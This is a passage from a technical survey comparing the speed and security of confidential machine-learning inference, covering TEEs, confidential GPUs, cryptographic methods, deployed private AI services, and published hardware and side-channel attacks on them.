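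*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) has the same issue with percentages. It tested two models on one H100 GPU in Google's cloud.

| | Mistral-7B, normal | Mistral-7B, protected | Qwen3-30B-A3B, normal | Qwen3-30B-A3B, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent per second | 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Time to first token | 280 s | 341 s | 395 s | 504 s |
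| Total tokens per second | 1,459 | 1,239 | 994 | 820 |

Time to first token rose by 21.8% for Mistral and 27.8% for Qwen. Throughput fell by 15.0% and 17.5% relative to the unprotected rate. Wang and colleagues report these throughput gaps as 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide by the protected rate.

The times to first token are minutes long because the server was overloaded. A Mistral answer took 35 s after its first token, at 28.5 tokens per second, so it had about 1,000 tokens. At 1,459 tokens per second, the unprotected server could finish about 1.5 such answers per second, but 10 new requests arrived every second. Requests therefore spent nearly all of the 280 s in a queue.

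Each request in such a queue waits longer than the one before it. For Mistral, a request arrived every 0.1 s and the unprotected server finished an answer every 0.69 s, so the wait grew by about 0.59 s per request. The protected server took 0.81 s per answer, so the wait grew by 0.71 s per request, or about 20% faster. The same calculation gives 26% for Qwen. Both figures are close to the measured increases in time to first token, so those increases mostly reflect the lower throughput. They are a poor guide to how long a user would wait on a server with spare capacity.

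#### Why the H100 results are higher

The H100 losses of 15.0% and 17.5% lie between Asad and Grunseid's figures for tuned and standard software. Older hardware probably doesn't explain why they exceed the tuned figures, because the slowdown per command is smaller on Hopper than on Blackwell. Software is a more likely cause. Verma and Drean give an overhead of about 14% on busy Hopper servers, close to the loss for Mistral, and *From Models to Services* puts the overhead below 7% for most language-model queries. But Wang and colleagues did not name their serving program or measure where the time went, so the cause is uncertain.

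Wang and colleagues found a larger loss for the model with more weights, whereas Verma and Drean usually found the opposite. On one H200, for example, Llama lost 8% of its throughput with 8 billion weights and 1% with 70 billion. The difference may come from the design of Wang's larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion weights for each token. Each step then involves relatively little arithmetic, so a fixed delay takes up a larger share of the step's time.

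| Study | GPU | Serving program | Effect of protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | SGLang, tuned | Throughput 0–6.5% lower |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | SGLang, standard | Throughput 34–39% lower |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four or eight B200s | SGLang, tuned | Throughput 1.5% or about 3% lower |
| Nvidia | B300 server | SGLang, tuned | Throughput 1.0–7.5% lower |
| Verma and Drean | One B300 | TensorRT-LLM, tuned | Time per token about 1% longer |
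| Verma and Drean | Eight B300s | vLLM, standard | Time per token 49–118% longer |
| Schambach and colleagues | One H200 | TensorRT-LLM, early 2025 | Throughput probably 26–39% lower |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Not named | Throughput 15.0% and 17.5% lower |

All of these teams include people whose employers have a stake in confidential computing. Confidential.ai and Tinfoil sell it, Nvidia makes the GPUs, and Wang and colleagues work at Anonym, a Mozilla company that handles advertising data privately. Schambach and colleagues come from TU Dresden and from Scontain, which makes the software that EnclaveX uses. Companies that sell protected inference have a reason to show that it is fast, although Asad and Grunseid, and Verma and Drean, also published large losses in speed for standard software.

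### Services in use

Apple, Meta and Google all run private AI services on protected hardware. In each case the user's phone checks the service before sending anything, and the company promises that its own staff cannot read the data.

**Apple's Private Cloud Compute** ran only on Apple's own chips, in Apple's data centres, when it started in 2024. In June 2026 Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that the service would also run on Google's servers, with Nvidia confidential GPUs (Blackwell models, according to Nvidia), Intel TDX and Google's Titan security chip. Google owns these servers, so this is a large-scale example of a host that must not learn the input.

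Apple adds its own safeguards to the confidential hardware. It keeps an append-only record, protected by public-key cryptography, of every Google machine in the service. For components that could leak user data, the attestation must rest on chips from at least two independent vendors, so that compromising one vendor is not enough to defeat it. Apple also publishes the software for inspection, and its devices will not communicate with a server running anything Apple has not approved. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over a summer preview period.

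**Meta's Private Processing** lets WhatsApp users summarise messages or get writing suggestions without showing the messages to Meta. It uses AMD's SEV-SNP and Nvidia H100 GPUs, according to Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025, updated October 2026).

1. The phone obtains an anonymous credential, which proves that it runs a genuine copy of WhatsApp without identifying the user.
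2. It connects through another company's relay, which hides its internet address from Meta. Meta therefore cannot steer one person's requests to a machine that it has tampered with.
3. The phone checks the attestation of the virtual machine and looks up the software's measurements in a public log that Cloudflare keeps.
4. It sends the request, encrypted with a temporary key that only the phone and the chosen virtual machine hold.

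Meta acknowledges that the H100 encrypts neither its memory nor the links between GPUs. Meta relies instead on the chip's packaging, the high speed of the links, and the lack of commercial equipment for tapping them. It is considering Blackwell GPUs, which encrypt the links.

Trail of Bits, the security firm that audited the service, concluded more generally in *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) that developers have to include all critical data in the attestation measurements and never trust anything outside them. Attestation lets the phone check only what the hardware has measured, so a host may be able to change the rest without failing the check.

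**Google's Private AI Compute** uses a similar design without Nvidia GPUs. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes how the user's device connects to a front-end server in an AMD confidential virtual machine. Each server checks the next before passing the request on, until the request reaches Google's own AI chips, called TPUs. Google says the TPU platform offers protection comparable to a typical TEE. The platform allows no command-line access, even in emergencies.

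Google owns the models, the machines and the chips, so the user depends on Google much more than in Apple's arrangement. An outside auditor has reviewed the design, and Google publishes hashes of the server software. As of November 2025, Google did not yet let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence but planned to in a later release.

Apple's and Google's documents contain no latency or throughput figures for these services, and Meta's white paper has no chapter on performance, so users cannot tell how much of their wait comes from the protection. Tinfoil has published benchmarks by Verma and Drean, but they measure the slowdown on test servers, not how long its customers wait.

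## Attacks on the hardware that the guarantee rests on

MLCapsule, Slalom, TEESlice and confidential GPUs all depend on attestation. The model owner or the user releases a secret after checking a signature from the hardware, but the signature proves only that the signer had the right key. Anyone who extracts an attestation key from a processor can sign a report that passes every check for a program running in ordinary, readable memory.

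With such a key, an MLCapsule customer could attest to a public key of their own and decrypt the weights when they arrive. A Slalom host could pose as the enclave and receive the user's input. A host that claimed to have a confidential GPU could collect both the prompts and the key to the weights. CryptoNets and Gazelle rely on lattice problems instead of a secret inside a chip, so these attacks do not affect them.

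### Foreshadow

*Foreshadow* (Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues, 2018) showed that an attacker could read the entire memory of SGX enclaves using only software. Processors save time by running some instructions before checking whether the program may run them. On Intel's chips, this let an attacker recover enclave data from the cache, a small, fast memory where the data is not encrypted. The attack worked even if the enclave's code had no mistakes and the enclave was not running.

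The researchers extracted the attestation keys from Intel's report-signing enclave. They then convinced a remote party that code they controlled outside SGX was running in a genuine enclave. They could also extract sealing keys, which would let an MLCapsule customer decrypt the weights on disk and set the query count to any number.

SGX attestation was anonymous at the time, so a verifier could not tell which machine had signed a report. One compromised machine therefore cast doubt on all the others, and Van Bulck and colleagues estimated that millions of devices were affected. Intel confirmed that the flaw affected all SGX-enabled Core processors of the Skylake and Kaby Lake generations, including the Core i7-6700 on which both MLCapsule and Slalom ran.

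Intel responded by updating the processors' microcode, the low-level instructions that a maker can change after sale, and operating systems needed updates too. Hanzlik and colleagues advised against the processors they had used, but they kept their design because they expected later hardware to provide the isolation that their proof assumes.

### The memory-bus attacks of 2025

A TEE encrypts data before sending it from the processor to the memory modules. On PCs, SGX varied the encryption with every write, so the same value looked different each time. Later server hardware needed far more protected memory, and Intel dropped this protection when it raised the limit from 512 MB to 1 TB (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026, *TEE.fail*).

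On these servers, the same value at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. If a program stores one bit of a secret key at some address, someone who knows what an encrypted 0 and an encrypted 1 look like at that address can read the bit without breaking the encryption.

In 2025 researchers showed three ways to exploit this with an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. A team from Georgia Tech and Purdue built WireTap and TEE.fail, which only record the traffic. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, also redirects memory accesses, so it can change data as well as read it.

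| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory type | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| Intel products | SGX on third-generation Xeon | SGX on third-generation Xeon | SGX and TDX on fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 |
| AMD products | None reported | SEV-SNP | SEV-SNP on Zen 5 |
| Equipment | Under $1,000 | Under $50 | Under $1,000 |
| Time needed | Under 45 minutes | Not given | About 15 minutes |
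| What it exposed | SGX attestation key | Contents of SGX enclaves; false attestation on AMD | Attestation key for SGX and TDX; signing keys inside an AMD virtual machine |

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) is the source for the Intel generations, and Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, describes Battering RAM in detail. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* gives WireTap's cost. Earlier work had estimated that such a setup cost about $170,000.

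Chuang and colleagues took the attestation key from an Intel machine with Intel's highest security rating, so a careful verifier would have accepted the machine. On AMD's Zen 5 processors, they attacked signing code that performs the same steps whatever the key is. This standard defence against side channels did not help because the leak came from the encrypted values.

#### Borrowing another computer's GPU

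TEE.fail did not extract any Nvidia key, and an interposer in the server's memory slots cannot reach the GPU's memory, which is inside the chip's package. But Chuang and colleagues could still run GPU work without protection while passing Nvidia's attestation. They forged the processor's report and presented a genuine Nvidia report from a GPU in another computer as their own. This worked because the checks did not tie the GPU to the machine that presented its report.

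*Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) lists as a goal that interposers on the server's buses, including the memory bus, cannot leak data or code. Nvidia encrypts each message between the processor and the GPU differently, so repeated data looks different each time. But Nvidia relies on Intel's or AMD's encryption for the virtual machine's own memory, and neither company promises protection against interposers.

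### When the host owns the machine

Intel responded to TEE.fail by repeating that such physical attacks are out of scope. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD gave the same reason for planning no mitigations. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has also indicated that no microcode update can change the memory encryption, so existing servers will stay vulnerable.

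Excluding physical attacks makes sense if the attacker is an outsider, who would struggle to get past a large cloud provider's guards, cameras and biometric locks and open a server. It makes much less sense if the attacker is the host. A TEE is supposed to hide data even from the owner of the hardware, but the owner can install an interposer. Researchers at KU Leuven name data-centre maintenance staff and government surveillance as possible routes to a server, and the attack leaves no trace.

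It fails completely when the customer owns the machine, as in MLCapsule, TEESlice and Nvidia's reference design for running secret models on customers' own servers. The customer has as much time as they like, and $1,000 is little compared with the cost of training a valuable model. The older PCs that MLCapsule used would have resisted these particular attacks, but Intel has dropped that version of SGX, partly for performance reasons, according to *TEE Anchor* (2026).

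A careful cloud provider does not fully protect its customers either, because a standard attestation report does not show where the machine is. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, gives Google's cloud as an example. Google publishes the firmware that starts its confidential virtual machines, so anyone can run it on their own TDX server and get a report that looks as if it came from Google's data centre.

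Several projects therefore try to prove who holds the hardware:

- Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement lets an operator sign a statement that it controls a particular processor. The tools had not shipped when the post appeared, and AMD had announced no equivalent.
- In Proof of Cloud, people check in person that a machine is under a known provider's control. This does not scale well, and the planned cryptographic version is not yet running.
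- *TEE Anchor* proposes endorsements by organisations that work across different makers' TEEs, since it considers a hardware fix unrealistic for now.

Apple's record of every Google machine in Private Cloud Compute serves a similar purpose. Such checks happen during attestation, so they should hardly slow inference. But they require trusting the operator, which the TEE was supposed to make unnecessary, and they don't protect a model owner whose customer operates the machine.

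### Forged reports without physical access

Two attacks published in 2026 broke AMD's SEV-SNP using only software. Meta's Private Processing and the front end of Google's Private AI Compute both rely on SEV-SNP. The attacks require control of the server's firmware, but they are in scope because AMD's threat model assumes the host has that control.

Researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed the first attack, called Fabricked, in April. According to *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* (Tom's Hardware), it stopped the processor from setting up the table that records which virtual machine owns each page of memory, even though the processor reported that setup had succeeded. The host could then read and change the memory of protected virtual machines and forge their attestation reports. The attack worked every time on Zen 5 processors.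 AMD has issued firmware updates for Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5.

Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, attacked the mechanism that should make such updates effective. Each AMD processor contains a secret seed, and the chip derives a signing key for each firmware version by repeatedly applying a one-way function to the seed, with fewer applications for newer versions. Firmware can calculate the keys of older versions but not of newer ones, so an attacker who breaks old firmware should not be able to pass the machine off as updated.

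Shen and Qin extracted the seed itself from EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP. Anyone who has the seed can sign a report for any firmware version, so requiring the latest version does not prevent forgery. But each chip has its own seed, and a verifier with a list of approved chips would still reject reports from any chip not on it.

### Does a neural network leak through its memory accesses?

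A host can learn about a program without reading its memory by watching which addresses it uses and how long it takes. Neural networks seem well protected against this because a dense or convolution layer multiplies the same weights in the same order for every input, and the host sees the same pattern each time. Privado, which runs networks in SGX, relies on this regularity.

The argument holds for the matrix multiplications, but not always for the steps between them. *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025) shows that an attacker can recover a network's weights by watching memory accesses during its activation functions. The risk is greatest when the host is a customer who wants the weights, as in MLCapsule. Programmers can avoid input-dependent steps in their own code, but they have to check the mathematical libraries too.

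#### Turning text into tokens

A language model's tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, looks up characters and pairs of neighbouring pieces in large tables. Unlike in a matrix multiplication, its next step depends on what it finds. The tables stay at the same addresses while the server runs, so the sequence of addresses it reads can identify the text.

*TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) used this to recover users' prompts from virtual machines protected by Intel TDX. The attack runs entirely in software on the host and worked on all three generations of Xeon processor tested. A confidential GPU does not prevent the attack, because the tokeniser runs on the CPU before the GPU receives anything. *OTRO* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reconstructed prompts were more than 90% similar to the originals.

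*TDXRay* (2026) reports that Intel and AMD responded differently to the attack. Intel replied that software inside the TEE can prevent it if programmers follow Intel's guidance. AMD described side channels of this kind as known and outside its threat model. Both replies leave the tokeniser's developers responsible for preventing the attack.

The standard defence is oblivious RAM, which shuffles the tables and adds dummy lookups so that the addresses reveal nothing. Its cost depends on how it is built:

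| Defence | Effect on speed |
|---|---|
| Simple version, tested for TDXRay | Lookups 53 to 369 times slower |
| Tuned version, tested by Lee and colleagues | Tokeniser 19.3 times slower; first token 3.1 times later on average, 5.1 times at worst |
| Tokeniser moved to the GPU, where the host cannot see the addresses | Tokeniser 632 times slower |
| OTRO | First token no later for long prompts on most models tested |

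Hornetz and colleagues consider the overhead of their defence acceptable because inference still takes most of the time, while Lee and colleagues consider it impractical. The disagreement is partly about what to measure. If tokenising normally takes about 11% of the wait for the first token, a tokeniser that takes 19.3 times as long makes that wait only 3.1 times as long. The extra delay matters little over the course of a long answer, but it matters a lot to someone waiting for a reply to appear.

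Lee and colleagues reduce the delay with OTRO, which keeps several shuffled copies of the tables and reshuffles the used ones in the background. This works because the tables never change. OTRO also tokenises one part of the prompt while the GPU processes the part before it. They tested it in a TDX virtual machine with an H100 GPU. The host can still see the length of the prompt.

#### Expert routing, early exit and output length

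Many large models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, chosen according to the token. *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2026) shows that a record of these choices reveals almost as much as the text itself, but it does not show how an attacker would get the record. *MoEcho* (2025) partly shows this by using four hardware side channels to infer prompts and answers.

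*GATEBLEED* (2025) used timing differences caused by the processor's power-saving to identify, with 100% accuracy, which of a model's experts had run. The test was easy because the model had only two experts, and one had more layers than the other. The leak is probably smaller on a confidential GPU, because the weights stay inside the chip's package, where the host cannot watch the memory accesses.

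Running every expert for every token would hide which experts the model chose, but it would also eliminate the savings in arithmetic that come from running only a few. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion weights per token, so running all of its experts would take roughly ten times as much arithmetic.

Other ways of saving work leak similarly. Some networks stop at an early layer when they are already confident. If a 12-layer classifier stops after four layers, it takes about a third of the time, so the host can tell from the time that the input was easy. *SparSEEty* (2026) extracts tokens from language-model servers that skip work depending on the input, even when they run inside confidential virtual machines. The host manages the virtual machine's memory and disk, so it can see which pages and disk sectors the server requests.

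Any language model leaks the length of its output, because it does another round of computation for each token. Suppose a medical assistant answers "no" when a screening result is normal and writes three paragraphs when it is abnormal. The host can tell the two apart by timing the reply. Padding every answer to the same length would hide the difference, but every user would then wait as long as the longest answer takes.

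## Where the extra time goes: the systems compared

The six systems hide different things from different parties, so a fast one cannot always replace a slow one. In MLCapsule and TEESlice the user owns the host, so the table's first two columns describe the same person.

| System | What the host cannot see | What the user cannot see | What the protection relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLCapsule | The weights | The weights | SGX |
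| Slalom | The input and the answer | The weights | SGX and the enclave's code |
| TEESlice | The privately trained slices | The slices | The TEE, and a fresh mask for every input |
| CryptoNets | The input and the answer | The weights | The lattice assumption; for a correct answer, also an honest host |
| Gazelle | The input and the answer | The weights and filter sizes | The lattice assumption, and two parties that follow the protocol |
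| Confidential GPU | The input, the answer and the weights | The weights | Nvidia, the processor maker and the software in the virtual machine |

Only the confidential GPU hides everything from a third-party host, but it also requires trusting the most companies. Yaluhin (2026), in *SoK: Confidential Transformer Inference and Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, scored five families of protection for language models on performance, utility and how well their assumptions fit real threats. No family did well on more than two of the three. Trusted hardware lost points because every scheme surveyed ignored the side channels to which such hardware is most exposed.

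### A formula for the time

The time for one protected inference is roughly

T = s·A + B/r + n·c + P + W

- A is the time that the plain arithmetic takes on the baseline hardware, and s is how many times slower the protected arithmetic runs. If the same processor does the same arithmetic, s is 1. It is large if the work moves from a GPU to an enclave, or from ordinary numbers to ciphertexts.
- B is the number of bytes that the system has to encrypt, decrypt or send, and r is how many it can handle per second.
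- n is the number of times the computation crosses a boundary, such as the edge of an enclave, the link to a GPU or the network between two parties. Each crossing has a fixed delay c, however little data it carries.
- P is the time for paging, which means swapping data in and out of a memory that is too small.
- W is the time lost when steps that normally overlap have to run one after another.

The overhead factor is T/A. If requests arrive steadily, T has to include the offline phase too.

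Measurements in *Beyond Latency* (Huang, Maeng and Suh, 2026) show how much the terms can vary for one system, ResNet-50 run on shared numbers by two parties that exchange messages at every non-linear step. The online times for one image, over five kinds of network link, imply about 0.93 s of arithmetic, 1.3 GB of data and 500 round trips. The table splits four of those times accordingly.

| Link | Arithmetic | Sending data | Round trips | Sum | Reported time |
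|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local, 50 GB/s, 0.02 ms | 0.93 s | 0.03 s | 0.01 s | 0.97 s | 0.97 s |
| Local, 1 GB/s, 0.02 ms | 0.93 s | 1.3 s | 0.01 s | 2.2 s | 2.2 s |
| Wide-area, 50 GB/s, 70 ms | 0.93 s | 0.03 s | 35 s | 36 s | 36 s |
| Wide-area, 70 MB/s, 70 ms | 0.93 s | 19 s | 35 s | 55 s | 55 s |

The fit is close because Huang and colleagues calculated the network delays in much the same way, from their counts of data and rounds. Over the slow wide-area link, an infinitely fast processor would save less than a second, and 700 times the bandwidth would save 19 s. The other 35 s come from the distance between the parties, and only a protocol with fewer rounds can reduce them.

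### The largest term in each system

| System | Largest term | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| MLCapsule | Bytes, in dense layers | Copying and decrypting the weights took 92 of the 97 ms in the largest layer tested |
| Slalom | Bytes | The GPU took at most 10% of the time; the enclave spent most of the rest on masks and checks |
| TEESlice | Slower arithmetic, then bytes | Layers inside the enclave took 61% of the time and data transfer 36% |
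| CryptoNets | Slower arithmetic | One pass took 250 s, with no messages between user and host during the computation |
| Gazelle | Bytes, on ordinary connections | 1.2 GB per photograph, or 99 s at 100 Mbps |
| Confidential GPU | Crossings or lost overlap on one GPU, bytes on several | About 12 µs extra per command; encrypted traffic between GPUs |

The formula fits **MLCapsule** less well for whole networks. MobileNet has about 17 MB of weights, which the enclave could decrypt in about 24 ms at the speed it reached in the largest dense layer. The enclave took 230 ms longer than the unprotected version, so decryption explains only about a tenth of the extra time. Hanzlik and colleagues do not break down the rest.

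Slalom's masks and checks fall under bytes because the time they take grows with the amount of data exchanged. In the offline phase, slower arithmetic adds the most time because the enclave prepares the masks itself.

Homomorphic encryption, like early enclaves, slows down when its data does not fit in memory. Huang and colleagues estimate that the largest layer of an encrypted ResNet-50 would need 228 GB of GPU memory. When a layer does not fit, the GPU has to keep swapping ciphertexts with the CPU's memory, which could make BERT-base about 30 times slower.

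On a confidential GPU, encrypting large blocks of data takes about 0.1 ns per byte, according to Asad and Grunseid. The extra 12 µs for one command is therefore long enough to encrypt about 120 KB, while a new token is only a few bytes. Sending fewer commands saves far more time than faster encryption would. A larger model also does more arithmetic per command, so the extra time is a smaller share of the total. This fits the figures in the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), which reports an overhead below 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion weights and near zero for one with 70 billion.

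With several GPUs, the largest term depends on how they divide the model. Asad and Grunseid lengthened the prompt from about 4,000 to 32,000 tokens in two tests:

- When pairs of GPUs shared the attention step, the loss of throughput rose from 9.0% to 14.5%, because longer prompts meant more encrypted traffic between them.
- When each GPU did its own attention step, the loss fell from 11.1% to 1.9%, because the fixed delays stayed the same while the arithmetic grew.

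The tests used different models and numbers of GPUs, so only the direction of each trend is comparable.

Timings that leave out the offline phase can omit the largest part of the running time. Huang and colleagues also tested function secret sharing, which replaces most of the messages in each non-linear step with keys prepared in advance. On the slow wide-area link, the small image classifier ResNet-20 processed about 6 images per second while the prepared keys lasted and 0.4 per second afterwards. The arithmetic was the same, and the rate fell because the system had to wait for new keys to arrive.

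### Three baselines for one network

With MLCapsule, MobileNet takes 2.16 times as long in an enclave as the same code takes outside it on the same desktop processor. Tramèr and Boneh ran MobileNet at 16 images per second in an enclave and at 900 on an Nvidia TITAN XP GPU, which is 56 times as fast. Both teams used an Intel Core i7-6700 processor. The table converts all four results to an average time per image.

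| How MobileNet ran | Time per image |
|---|---|
| MLCapsule's enclave | 427 ms |
| MLCapsule's code outside the enclave | 197 ms |
| Slalom's baseline, the whole network in an enclave | about 62 ms |
| Slalom's unprotected GPU | about 1.1 ms |

MLCapsule is therefore 2.2 times slower than its own code without protection, about 7 times slower than another enclave on the same kind of chip, and about 380 times slower than a GPU of the period. The first figure matters most to a customer whose PC has no graphics card, while the last matters more to a provider deciding whether to ship its model or keep it on GPU servers.

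MLCapsule took much longer than Slalom's enclave, but protection cannot be the reason, because even MLCapsule's unprotected run took three times as long. Hanzlik and colleagues built the MLCapsule prototype on Slalom's code but do not mention the difference. The teams may have used different compiler settings or different versions of the network.

Ratios can be compared across systems more reliably than absolute times because such differences partly cancel. If inefficient code makes the protected and unprotected runs both take twice as long, the overhead factor stays the same. An absolute time includes all the inefficiency, so a reader comparing 427 ms with 62 ms would wrongly conclude that MLCapsule's protection was seven times as slow as Slalom's baseline.

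But the cancellation fails when the extra time is fixed, as in MLCapsule's largest dense layer, where compiler optimisation raised the overhead factor from 3 to 21. Very light tasks can also produce very large ratios. *A Pragmatic Comparison of Cryptographic Computation Technologies for Machine Learning* (2026) reports that secure multi-party computation was about 600 times slower than plain code on linear regression, a model with a single linear step. But it took only 0.079 s regardless of how many input values the model had, so most of that time was probably a fixed delay.

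Tramèr and Boneh's GPU drew 85 W, and the processor running the enclave drew 30 W. The GPU's advantage is therefore at least 18-fold in energy per image, compared with more than 50-fold in speed.

### The choices in 2018

Tramèr and Boneh compared Slalom with four alternatives, using an enclave that runs the whole network as the baseline of 1. One of the alternatives was SafetyNets, a 2017 system in which the server proves mathematically that its answer is correct but hides nothing.

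| Approach | Detects wrong answers | Hides the input from the server | Hides the model from the server | Hides the model from the user | Relative throughput |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyNets | Yes | No | No | No | At most 1/200 |
| Gazelle | No | Yes | No | Yes | At most 1/1,000 |
| Whole network in an enclave | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Slalom | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 4–20 |
| Unprotected GPU | No | No | No | Yes | At least 50 |

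The upper end of Slalom's range applies to checking answers without hiding the input. With both, it was 4 to 11.

The figures for the two cryptographic systems are rough because each ran on its own hardware. SafetyNets processed about 13 inputs per second on a notebook processor, while the enclave processed more than 3,500 per second with the same network. Gazelle took 3.5 s to classify a photograph, and the enclave classified 450 per second, so Gazelle was about 1,600 times slower. Including its offline phase, Gazelle was about 5,800 times slower.

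In 2018, an operator thus had to give up either most of the GPU's speed or some of the protection. Tramèr and Boneh argued that TEEs would be at least ten times less efficient than the best unprotected hardware for modern neural networks. This is no longer true in data centres, because confidential GPUs bring the fastest hardware into the TEE. On well-tuned servers, the last row and the row for a whole network in an enclave now differ in speed by only a few per cent.

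TEEs can now run much faster than cryptographic systems. By the ratios in the table, Gazelle would have been at least 50,000 times slower than a TEE with the speed of a GPU. Later protocols are faster, but they run larger networks. EncFormer, for example, was still about 28,000 times slower than a plain GPU.

### Protected processors and protected GPUs on one model

Enclaves on ordinary processors have improved too. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, ran the language model Llama2 7B on recent Intel server processors with SGX and with TDX, and on an Nvidia H100 GPU in confidential computing mode. They gave the model prompts of 1,024 tokens for the main processor tests and measured these overheads:

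| Protection | Baseline | Overhead |
|---|---|---|
| SGX | Same processor, no virtual machine | 4.8–6.2% |
| TDX | Same processor, no virtual machine | 5.5–10.7% |
| TDX | Same processor, ordinary virtual machine | 3.0–7.0% |
| H100 | Rented virtual machine with an unprotected H100 | 4.4–7.5% |

The third row is the fairer one to compare with the last, because the researchers rented the H100 and could not test it without a virtual machine. By that comparison, the slowdowns for TDX and the H100 are about equal. Comparing the second row with the last may make the H100's slowdown look smaller than TDX's.

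These percentages are much lower than MLCapsule's because a 7-billion-weight model now fits in protected memory, so the enclave does not have to unseal the weights for every query. Chrapek and colleagues traced the model's layers under TDX and found the largest delays in steps that move a lot of data, which suggests that memory encryption is the cause. On the GPU, they attribute the overhead to transfers and launching commands, the same boundary crossings that Asad and Grunseid measured on newer chips.

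A related problem, memory placement, has replaced paging on large servers. These servers often have two processors, each with its own memory, and a program runs best when each processor uses its own. Neither SGX nor TDX handled this placement properly. Using both processors raised TDX's overhead to 12–24% and SGX's to as much as 230%, partly because the traffic between the processors is encrypted.

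A processor with a low overhead can still be slower than a GPU. The H100 was much faster in absolute terms but cost more to rent. For small workloads, a token from the confidential GPU cost up to twice as much as one from a TDX machine at the cloud prices Chrapek and colleagues used.

### Cryptographic methods on the same hardware

Chrapek and colleagues cite an overhead of up to 10,000 times for homomorphic encryption, which they did not test. Huang and colleagues tested homomorphic encryption and two-party computation on the same type of machine, with an Nvidia A6000 GPU, but did not test a TEE. The table gives their times for one input. The two-party figures are for the method that exchanges messages at each non-linear step and include the offline phase.

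| Network | Homomorphic encryption | Two parties, 1 GB/s local link | Two parties, slow wide-area link |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 1.7 s | 0.07 s | 14 s |
| ResNet-50 | 164 s (estimate) | 2.5 s | 59 s |
| BERT-Tiny | 4.0 s | 0.24 s | 33 s |
| BERT-base | 149 s (estimate) | 9.1 s | 243 s |

The larger networks did not fit on the GPU under homomorphic encryption, so Huang and colleagues estimated their times by scaling up those of smaller layers. Two-party computation was faster on every network over the local link, but homomorphic encryption was faster on three of the four over the slow link. The local figures are less realistic, because two parties that must not share their parts are unlikely to be in the same building under one operator.

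The nearest thing to a common task in these studies is running a Llama model with 7 billion weights. In Chrapek and colleagues' main tests, this took well under 0.2 s per token in SGX or TDX. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), which collects figures from earlier papers, gives about five minutes per token for one multi-party system and eight for BumbleBee, the two-party system that runs on ordinary processors. BumbleBee therefore took at least 2,400 times as long as SGX or TDX. The hardware differed, and the multi-party systems do not require trust in a chip maker, but tuning and faster machines are unlikely to close the gap.

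## How batch size changes the cost per image

Most of the times compared so far are for one input at a time. A system that processes several images in one pass can spread part of the work across them. Let B now be the batch size rather than a number of bytes. If a pass takes a fixed time F plus a time V for each image, then

time of the pass = F + V·B
cost per image = F/B + V

F is the time spent on work the system does once per pass, such as decrypting the weights or waiting for a message to cross a network. V is the time spent on work it repeats for each image, such as masking that image. Increasing the batch size helps most when the batch is small. The time per image is 2V at B = F/V and 1.1V at ten times that batch size, beyond which adding more images saves almost nothing.

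A batch also needs memory. Suppose an enclave needs w bytes for data that all the images share and a bytes for each image, and has M bytes of protected memory. Once the batch no longer fits, the processor has to swap data in and out, which adds a penalty P(B):

cost per image = F/B + V + P(B), where P(B) = 0 as long as w + a·B ≤ M

Truong and colleagues' tests of VGG-16 with little protected memory showed how large this penalty can be.

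Larger batches can reduce the time per image without reducing the overhead factor, because they speed up unprotected inference too. The overhead factor falls only if protection lengthens the fixed time per batch by a larger factor than it lengthens the time that grows with the number of images.

### An estimate for MLCapsule

Hanzlik and colleagues did not publish times for larger batches, so the figures here are estimates. VGG-16 took 1,145 ms in MLCapsule's enclave and 736 ms outside it. The enclave unseals the weights once per pass, however many images it processes. The estimates rest on the generous assumption that the whole 409 ms difference is overhead that is likewise fixed per pass.

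Memory limits the batch size. VGG-16's second convolution takes in 64 channels of 224×224 numbers and produces the same amount. At four bytes per number, the input and output together take up about 26 MB per image.

| Images in the batch | Extra time per image | Total time per image | Overhead factor | Memory for this layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 409 ms | 1,145 ms | 1.56 | 26 MB |
| 2 | 205 ms | 941 ms | 1.28 | 51 MB |
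| 3 | 136 ms | 872 ms | 1.19 | 77 MB |
| 4 | 102 ms | 838 ms, plus swapping | 1.14, plus swapping | 103 MB |

A fourth image would exceed the 90 MB available, so three is the practical limit. The real saving would also be smaller, because some of the extra time recurs for every image. A convolution of this size took 14 ms longer in the enclave than outside, but unsealing its 147 KB of weights accounts for only about 0.2 ms of that.

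The enclave could avoid the memory limit by running the convolutions one image at a time and then running the dense layers on 32 images together, loading the dense weights once. Dense layers hold 89% of VGG-16's weights, but their input is only 25,088 numbers per image, or about 100 KB. If the extra time is proportional to the size of the weights, the overhead factor would fall to about 1.07.

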